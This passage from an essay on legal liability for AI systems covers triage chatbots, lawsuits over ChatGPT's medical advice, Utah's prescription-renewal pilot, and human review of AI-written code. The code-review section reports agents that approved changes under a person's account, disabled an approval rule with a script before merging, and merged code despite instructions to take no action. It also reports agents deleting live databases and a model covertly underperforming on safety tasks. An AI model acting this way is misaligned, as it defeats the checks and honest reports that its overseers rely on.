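The researchers' prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter, rely only on the information given and ask no questions. A triage nurse working that way would probably make more mistakes too. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much this affected the results. They gave the original 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the kind of answer allowed. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies behind the 52% figure.

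| Wording of the case | Kind of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

An earlier version of the paper attributed the models' errors to the answer format rather than their ability, and one of its experiments seemed to support this. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. In the fuller experiment, free text did slightly worse overall than picking a letter, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped the claim that natural conversation prevents the errors.

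The free-text misses were also milder than the 50% suggests. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and converted each written answer into one of the four levels. Every miss was rated "within 24 to 48 hours". When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis, for example, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of these answers considered them safe. A court would look at the words the patient received, so a patient given that advice would have a weaker claim than one told only to wait. But conditional advice protects only people who can judge whether they meet the condition, and the woman on the night line could not tell that she was short of breath.

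The reply does not show that ChatGPT Health avoids these errors, because the researchers tested other models; the product was unavailable where they work. One weakness also remained in the models they tested, which recommended the emergency department in at most a third of responses when the asthma patient gave only symptoms, whatever the format. The reviewing doctor doubted that this patient needed to go there, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. An English court applying *Bolam* might find that the advice was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors shared that view, but one doctor's opinion would not be enough.

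### Newer models and human staff

ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5 during the January test. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), OpenAI reported in May that GPT-5.5 Instant had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%, drawing on reviews of over 700,000 responses by more than 260 physicians. But factual accuracy does not ensure good triage, since the model in the asthma case drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

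*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a more direct test, using questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. These numbers are small, but if one company's product misses 8% of high-risk cases and a competitor's misses 22%, the competitor will find it difficult to argue in court that nobody could have done better.

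In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 test on 37 emergency patients, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 41% of cases, the newer ChatGPT 4.0 in 22%, and Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker, in 14%. A developer that chose a general model in 2023 would have had a safer alternative.

Comparing the models with nurses is harder. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of all its responses in the respiratory test, not far above the 3.7% of calls that nurses under-triaged in the Danish study. But a third of the test responses concerned high-risk patients, while most people who ring an out-of-hours service have something minor. *Assessing the utility of artificial intelligence throughout the triage outpatients* compared ChatGPT with triage staff on the same 45 patients and found that they agreed in at least 93% of cases. However, the staff were choosing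 which hospital department a patient should visit, and a mistake there is much less dangerous than a mistake about whether to send an ambulance.

Real callers also describe their symptoms less well than a clinician writing a test case. ArentFox Schiff cites an Oxford experiment with more than 1,200 people. Chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them all the details, but people who consulted the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time. Users left out symptoms, and the chatbots failed to ask about them. Any company that sells a replacement for nurses should expect callers to leave out symptoms.

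### When a maker should have known

OpenAI has acknowledged that people use ChatGPT for medical questions. In its announcement of ChatGPT Health, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Not a Doctor*, the company described health as one of the most common uses, with hundreds of millions of people asking about it every week.

A published error rate makes it much easier to prove that the maker could foresee a particular mistake. Suppose that in April 2026 ChatGPT Health told someone with worsening asthma to wait. The patient could argue that the January test, published in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February, had already put OpenAI on notice. Someone who received the same advice before publication would have to show what OpenAI knew or should have found out for itself. That might not be very hard either, because OpenAI's own benchmark for medical AI includes emergency triage, and the outside researchers collected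 all 960 responses in three days.

Because of the same study, a hospital that replaced its nurses with a similar product in April would also struggle to say that it had no reason to doubt the product. Published tests therefore strengthen claims against makers without weakening claims against hospitals. They are less useful against the maker of a different product, unless the two products share a model or the weakness appears in many models, as it did with the asthma patient who gave only symptoms.

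A developer might avoid testing its product because the results could become evidence against it. Negligence law discourages this because a developer can also be liable for errors that a reasonable developer would have discovered. Independent tests help too, since they can go ahead even if the developer chooses not to test.

An application developer can probably reduce some triage errors even if the model developer does nothing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction that told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90% in a single run, better than any model in the main experiment. An application developer could write such an instruction in an afternoon, without access to the model's training. The instruction may have a drawback,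 since Claude models that reasoned at length did slightly worse with it than those that did not, mainly because they recommended unnecessarily urgent care.

An improvement can become evidence that an older version was defective. American courts generally do not let claimants use later repairs to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. A claimant in California might use OpenAI's later models to argue that a safer design had been feasible, although OpenAI could reply that the necessary techniques did not exist when it released the earlier model.

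### The lawsuits over delayed care

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) is about this case, *Winters v. OpenAI*.

Winters alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It allegedly drew up a recovery plan and assured him that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tender groin were not serious. According to the complaint, as reported by Quartz (2026), ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and said that only eight to ten more episodes would justify seeing a professional. In July 2025 a large blood clot blocked the circulation in his lungs and nearly killed him.

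According to the complaint, his doctors blamed the clot on long periods of immobility. If they are right, the advice to rest may have helped cause the clot as well as delayed its treatment. He would still have to prove that he would have moved more or seen a doctor sooner without ChatGPT. His case should be easier to prove in one respect than a claim about a phone call, because both sides of the conversation were in writing.

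The January test is of little direct use to Winters, since it was run on a different model six months after his injury. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, his complaint cites the company's system card, a document describing a model's risks, in which OpenAI acknowledged that people might treat GPT-4o as human and come to depend on it emotionally. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk of dependence, but weaker evidence that it knew its model would mistake signs of a blood clot for something else.

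According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, OpenAI responds that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The argument about foreseeable misuse applies here because OpenAI also promotes a product for health questions. No clinician stood between ChatGPT and Winters, so OpenAI cannot easily claim that it only had to warn a doctor.

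Besides money, Winters asks the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it, and to require ChatGPT to end conversations automatically in a medical emergency. An audit could protect other users. Ending the conversation seems less likely to help, since a person having a heart attack would be better off if ChatGPT kept telling them to call an ambulance.

In a second case, filed in May 2026, Leila Turner-Scott is suing OpenAI over her son Sam Nelson's fatal overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports her claim that ChatGPT gave him false information about drugs and did not actively encourage him to seek help as his risk grew. Meetali Jain, a lawyer involved in both cases, told Dataconomy (2026) that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT as "a de facto medical triage system". OpenAI says that Nelson used an earlier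 version that is no longer available, but this does not answer a claim about the version he used.

ArentFox Schiff reports that the San Francisco court has added Winters's case to the coordinated ChatGPT cases. The coordinated cases numbered twelve in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). All the claims about medical advice remain allegations.

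### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Both lawsuits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Utah has allowed another company's AI to do some of a doctor's work. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Its AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional wrote the original. Renewing prescriptions is a narrower job than triage, but it also depends on noticing when a patient needs a doctor, for instance because of a new side effect.

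The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for running and monitoring the system and requires it to cover the state's losses from any claims. Injured patients keep all their legal remedies. In return, the state promises not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or to discipline a doctor merely because their name appears on a renewal, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. The patient could still try to sue that doctor.

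Human review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

From the second phase on, a review can reveal a mistake but may come too late for the patient affected. In the third phase, reviewers could also miss rare faults for some time. If the AI made 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, there would be ten dangerous renewals a month, and reviewers who checked 5–10% of all renewals at random would see at most one of them on average. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often its AI and the physicians agree, but sets no score it must reach before moving to the next phase.

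The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. TechTarget quotes its argument that a renewal requires clinical judgment, because someone must check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the medicine still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the state did not suspend the pilot. The reply was fair about the first phase but did not address the later phases, in which the AI is supposed to work without that review.

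A few weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed some of the board's concerns in detail. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of about 190 drugs the AI may renew. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, planned surgery and common painkillers that increase bleeding, and refer the patient to a physician after any worrying answer. The memorandum also defended the pilot, noting that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills with only the patient's dispensing history. It acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them.

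This exercise is the best evidence that makers can foresee errors when the job is narrow enough. Experts could go through 190 drugs and say what might go wrong with each, but nobody could draw up a similar list for everything people ask ChatGPT. If Doctronic skipped the questions about bleeding and a patient on blood thinners bled to death, the company could not plausibly call the death unforeseeable.

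Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's decisions generally matched those of physicians in the first five months. However, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The pilot was also still in its first phase, so these results are weak evidence of how the AI would perform unsupervised. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the AI can renew prescriptions after that only under the one extension the agreement allows, which can last up to a year.

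### What the malpractice policy settles

Doctronic's pilot also has malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests this insurance could influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. A company that insures its software the way a doctor insures a practice seems to be accepting a doctor's duty of care. The state agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources, but not malpractice insurance.

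When the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, however, they said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance normally pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a court had enforced the cap against a patient with a $500,000 injury who had paid little or nothing in fees, the patient would have received $200 and the insurer would have paid almost nothing.

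A court might well have refused to enforce those terms, as the California court did with the hospital's waiver in *Tunkl*. The state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". The state's lawyers therefore deserve at least as much credit from patients as the insurer does.

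The policy makes it more likely that a patient who wins will get paid. It does not determine whether a court would compare the AI with a competent physician or treat it as a possibly defective product, or whether the developer of an underlying model would share the liability. The first serious claim may not answer these questions either, because insurers often settle, and a settlement would compensate the patient without setting a precedent.

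### Insurers' doubts about AI

Other makers may find such cover hard to get. Insurers prefer independent risks, and errors by copies of one model are not independent. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million triage claim each year. If nurses make the mistakes, the insurer can expect about five claims a year and will almost never see 20. If all 500 hospitals use the same application, and there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update causes a claim at every one, the average is still five claims a year, but the insurer owes $500 million in the year of a bad update.

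Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced exclusions for generative AI, including one that removes cover for bodily injury arising from it under general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. Insurers do not have to use these clauses, so two hospitals using the same application may have very different cover.

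Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a system performs worse than it did in its initial tests. That cover would suit a hospital whose application got worse after an update. It might not help with the night line, where the application may have ignored callers' breathing from the first day and performed as it had in testing.

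ArentFox Schiff advises health organisations to check that their professional, general and technology policies cover claims over AI products, and to negotiate indemnities from suppliers for under-triage. The application developer should also check its own policies. Technology policies often exclude bodily injury, on the assumption that a general liability policy will cover it. If the general policy now excludes generative AI, a small company that sells a triage application could pay for both policies and still be uninsured for a claim over a patient's heart attack.

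## Whether a remaining human reviewer catches the errors: code review

AI products' manuals and model developers' contracts often require the customer to have a person check the output. If an error gets through, the maker can blame the customer for not checking properly. That is fair if a competent reviewer would usually have found the error, but if even careful people tend to miss such errors, the requirement shifts the loss to the customer without making anyone safer.

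A reviewer often has information that the model lacks, such as what the customer really wanted, and may find it easier to reject a bad answer than to write a good one. But people who watch a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop looking for mistakes. Software is a good field for studying which of these effects matters more, because code repositories record who proposed, reviewed and approved each change.

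### From reading code to supervising reviewers

Engineers normally review each other's changes in a pull request, a page that lists the lines a change adds and removes. They then merge the approved changes into the shared program. AI tools were first used in this process to post comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compared 16 such tools on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and review code, and found that developers changed their code in response to some tools much more often than others.

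When models began to write the changes as well, reading them became the slow part. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that each of the company's engineers was producing three times as much code as a year earlier. Its customers complained that many pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic responded with a team of AI agents that reviews each change. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. The second figure shows that the tool raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses, because engineers mark only the findings it reports.

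Anthropic's tool left approval to a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that its AI reviewer could also approve changes. The feature is off by default, but once an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the number a project requires before a merge.

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) and two colleagues explain that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents test each change and look for bugs and security holes. A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author of the change.

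Between June and September 2026 the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that a firm can cut human reading without breaking its product more often. But the figures come from a company that sells the reviewing tool. The team also undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a security hole could stay in the program for years without affecting the figures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also notes that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, so machine review can waste effort too.

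Having people read every change again would take a lot of labor. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day across the company in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full day's work for 625 people. A contract that required a human to read every line would therefore limit how much code a firm could produce. That limit may be reasonable for pacemaker software, but few firms would accept it for all their code.

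### How often does anyone read the change?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. The 61% includes some pull requests that a maintainer read without commenting, and the other 39% includes some that only another agent reviewed.

Developers seem to have become more careful since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined merged changes written by AI agents. More than half had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, about the same as for changes written by people.

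The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had told the agent to write it. The figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues treat both choices as defensible. Counting the developer as the author seems better for deciding who was careful, because a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction will probably not notice the mistake when the code comes back. A second reader used to protect against that.

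*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 364 merged agent-written changes. In 79% of them, nobody had visibly asked for a correction or edited the code. Reviewers had stepped in on 29 of 49 changes by Copilot, but on only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Some untouched changes may have been right the first time, so these numbers do not prove carelessness, but they suggest that how a team works with a particular tool makes a large difference.

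Reviewers reject a good deal of AI work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five projects in which someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Once approved, the two were equally likely to be merged. This is evidence that reviewers don't simply click "approve", though some may be reacting to the name on the change. In one project, maintainers merged a deletion a person proposed, but the same deletion stalled when it came from a bot's account.

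*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people review it. Participants reviewed Python files containing faults the researchers had inserted. People had written all the code, but notes credited some sections to an invented AI tool. As the title indicates, reviewers spent longer on the labelled code without scrutinising it any differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of human review. The extra time is a burden on the customer, but it does not prove that reviewers caught more errors.

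### An approval by nobody in particular

A contract that requires human approval is hard to enforce if an agent can give the approval in a person's name. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes an agent doing this at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead and which analyses borrowers' documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change.

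Excluding routine updates by a bot, the team merged 263 changes into the main program between 3 and 16 October 2026, and all of them had such an approval. For 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, and 57 of those 71 showed signs that an agent had also helped write the change. GitHub's records show two people agreeing on each of these changes, but in some cases there may have been no human decision. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to the agents, without recording which.

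The agents could also switch off the approval rule. On 29 September, before the company enforced the rule consistently, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions did not reliably stop the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

The company's two other engineers said they reviewed code more by checking what review agents had found or by testing it than by reading every line. Both thought review was useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real financial data. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer, although the automatic check had passed. Reading the change by itself added little. A nurse who approves calls from written summaries would probably also learn more by listening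 to a few of the recordings.

This evidence comes from one company with three engineers over a few weeks, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But if a customer sued over a faulty change, the firm would naturally offer the approval record as evidence that it had taken care, and it could not say who had decided to approve those 71 changes. Manji recommends that agents have their own accounts and that only people's approvals count. A model developer that requires human review could ask for the same arrangement with little burden on its customers.

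### Experiments with deliberate mistakes

Project records cannot show how many bugs a reviewer missed, since nobody knows how many there were. Experimenters can find out by planting errors. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, some starting from an automatically generated review. Developers who started from one mostly agreed with the model's findings and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. They found more minor problems than developers working without it, but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

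The models are much better now, so a 2026 tool would probably point to more of the serious bugs, but reviewers who still looked only where it pointed would miss the rest. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish firm WirelessCar generally preferred to have the AI's review first. That arrangement is the most likely to direct their attention, so their preference does not settle whether they would catch the errors the AI missed.

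Licensed experts can also be misled by bad advice. In a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing trouble from written cases. They were right 73% of the time without AI, about 76% with a good AI model, and about 62% with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly help, even when the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

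Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of them saw ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, and a current model would give wrong advice in far fewer than half of real cases. Rarer errors would do less harm, but they would also give a doctor less reason to stay suspicious.

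Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The law firm's criticism of the footnote is fair, but the newer trials support the FDA's concern.

People and models can also do better together. In 2024, OpenAI researchers planted bugs in code and had people review it with the help of a model trained to criticise code. These pairs found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a radiologist read every mammogram, while AI software selected which ones a second radiologist would also read and marked suspicious areas. This detected 29% more cancers than the usual two readers, with 44% less reading.

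Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better. This is a problem for a contract that relies on human review, because the reviewer is least likely to improve the output of the best products. A reviewer may still be worth keeping to catch the occasional mistake that would kill someone, but the maker cannot assume that adding a person makes the output safer.

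Some poor work is even harder to detect than a wrong answer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some tasks without disclosing it. A customer could hardly tell this from an honest failure at a difficult task.

### Outages and deleted data

Amazon has had two disputed incidents. In December 2025, a service that shows its cloud customers what they are spending failed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro act without a mandatory second check and that the failure lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had given the tool the wrong access rights, and that the same could have happened with any tool. It added that the outage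 affected one service in one of 39 regions.

These accounts are compatible. A person gave the agent too much access, and nobody else had to approve what it did. Calling this user error blames the nearest engineer, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, even though the company had decided which checks to require. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought a second person would help.

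In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Fortune (2026), drawing partly on the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents and that someone then deleted the reference. Amazon said that none of the failures involved code written by AI. In one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. The company updated its guidance and denied reports that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

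By Amazon's own account, an AI tool gave bad advice in that incident, and the person who was supposed to judge that advice followed it. This makes it hard to accept Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI. Without an independent investigation, outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed to the other failures.

Human review may come too late when an agent can act directly on live data. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported another case the following April, in which the deletion took nine seconds. A reviewer watching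 the agent could not have stopped it in time, but withholding permission to delete the data would have prevented it.

Older safeguards also fail. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked the Microsoft and Federal Aviation Administration outages of November 2026 to AI. In both, a routine change caused a problem that existing checks missed. A court should therefore compare AI-assisted review with the imperfect review that firms did before.

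### Why few people can sue over a bad review

Programmers do not need a licence, and American courts have seldom held them to a professional's duty of care. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court refused to create a claim for "computer malpractice", reasoning that a job's technical difficulty and importance to business were not enough to justify greater liability. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana appeal court was friendlier to customers, holding that a programmer who agrees to write software implicitly promises to have the ordinary skill of the trade. Because that promise is made to the customer, it does not help strangers whose records leak.

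Most software failures also cost people money without injuring them, and negligence law usually leaves such losses to contract. One such failure, though not caused by AI, came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, a customer, put its losses at $500 million and accused the firm of releasing the update without proper testing. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed. A month later, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by stranded passengers because federal airline law overrode it.

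With so few cases, courts have not had to decide how carefully a firm must review code that a model wrote. If most firms stop reading it, a defendant's argument that it followed common practice would not be a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

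### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law is becoming more specific. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation from 2024, covers most software and devices that connect to a network and that companies sell in the EU. It leaves out some products with their own rules, such as medical devices, and online services that are not part of a product. Its duties fall on the manufacturer:

| From | What the manufacturer must do |
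|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, test and review their security regularly, check components from other companies, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years |

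The most serious breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the second set of duties unless the manufacturer substantially changes the products, but the reporting duty applies to them now.

The Act requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security without requiring a person to do them. A firm could therefore use a model for all its reviews, as long as they were effective. If they were not, the firm could not excuse itself by blaming the model, because the manufacturer is responsible for its product whoever wrote or checked the code. The duty to check other companies' components probably would not cover an AI reviewer used only during development, since the reviewer is not part of the product. On this question, the Act is close to the view that the organisation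 keeps its duty.

It does not give injured customers a right to damages. A breach could help someone suing under the new product liability directive, through that directive's presumption about broken safety rules. Neither law would help a company that lost only money.

### Making the maker prove that oversight works

Some lawyers want a stricter rule for developers who rely on a human check. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the developer should have to prove its tool is "capable of being overseen". If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer had been negligent. The developer could rebut this by showing it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Organisations that use AI would also have to design the reviewer's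 job around what people can really do and train reviewers on how the system fails.

Htin starts from Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a firm merges 2,000 changes a month, and having an engineer read them costs $25 each, or $50,000 in total. If one change in 1,000 has a flaw that costs $200,000, the firm can expect to lose $400,000 a month. An engineer who catches half of the flaws saves $200,000, so the firm would be negligent not to have the changes read. If AI reviewers have already reduced the flaws to one in 20,000 changes, the expected loss is $20,000, and the same engineer saves only $10,000, a fifth of what the reading costs.

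The calculation depends on how many errors the human catches, a number that makers rarely publish. Htin notes that it may be close to zero for some tasks. A hospital may buy a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, and doctors can hardly verify those patterns. Everyone might then escape fault under the usual formula, since no affordable amount of checking would have helped. This is the best argument for shifting the burden to the developer, which wrote the check into the manual knowing it could not work.

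The proposal's weak point is how it lets the developer clear itself. Following a risk management standard produces documents, but Bashi's approvals show that a record can look complete when nobody knows whether a person made the decision. Htin would also require tools for high-stakes decisions to show which data the model relied on, but Jabbour's trial gives little reason to expect much from that. Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's looks more promising. A code reviewer could write down the likely problems before opening the model's review. This would take longer, but it should make the reviewer less likely to check only what the model flagged.

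A developer could offer better proof by planting errors. Airport security systems already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A company selling an AI code reviewer could plant 40 flaws in changes that the AI had passed and count how many its customers' engineers caught. If they caught only 12, the company could still sell the product, but it should not be able to defend a lawsuit by saying that an engineer was there to catch what the AI missed.

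The customer would have to repeat the test with its own staff, because an engineer with ten minutes per change will catch more errors than one with thirty seconds. Repeating the test would burden small firms, and it makes most sense where a missed error could injure someone or expose a lot of personal data. Because an engineer who misses a planted flaw will approve it, the system would have to remove the flaw before the merge.

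## Whether anyone was owed a duty to begin with: content moderation

The hospital owed its callers a duty of care before it bought the application, so lawyers can argue over that duty. A social media platform that replaces its moderators may have owed its users no such duty. Moderators made users safer by taking down threats, scams and images of abuse, but an American hurt by a post that a moderator missed could seldom sue the moderator's employer. If the platform now uses a model that misses more, users lose some of that protection, but the platform may not have breached any duty.

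Platforms' lawyers can conclude that automation is an ordinary business decision. Their critics reply that platforms are responsible for more than individual posts. European statutes give platforms duties to their users, American courts are starting to hold platforms liable for their own designs, and a company that learns one of its users is dangerous may have to warn someone.

### What Section 230 protects

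In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards, so a service that removed nothing might have been safer from lawsuits. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or certain sex trafficking claims.

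In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted ads on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and the ads gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for negligence, alleging that it was slow to remove the posts after he complained and let new ones appear. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim, even though AOL knew about the posts. On that reasoning, Section 230 protects a platform whether a moderator or a model misses a harmful post, because a user wrote the post in either case.

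The section applies less well to a model's own words. It protects a service only from liability for information that another "information content provider" supplied, and it defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot composes sentences that no user wrote. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted the section as members of Congress, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots. A company could still argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, but this argument is more convincing for a summary of a user's post than for advice the model makes up.

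Moderation models also generate text. Suppose a platform's model mistakenly bans a man for child exploitation and sends the other members of his group a notice giving that reason. Section 230 would probably protect the ban, but the false accusation came from the platform, so he would have a better chance suing for defamation than suing over the ban.

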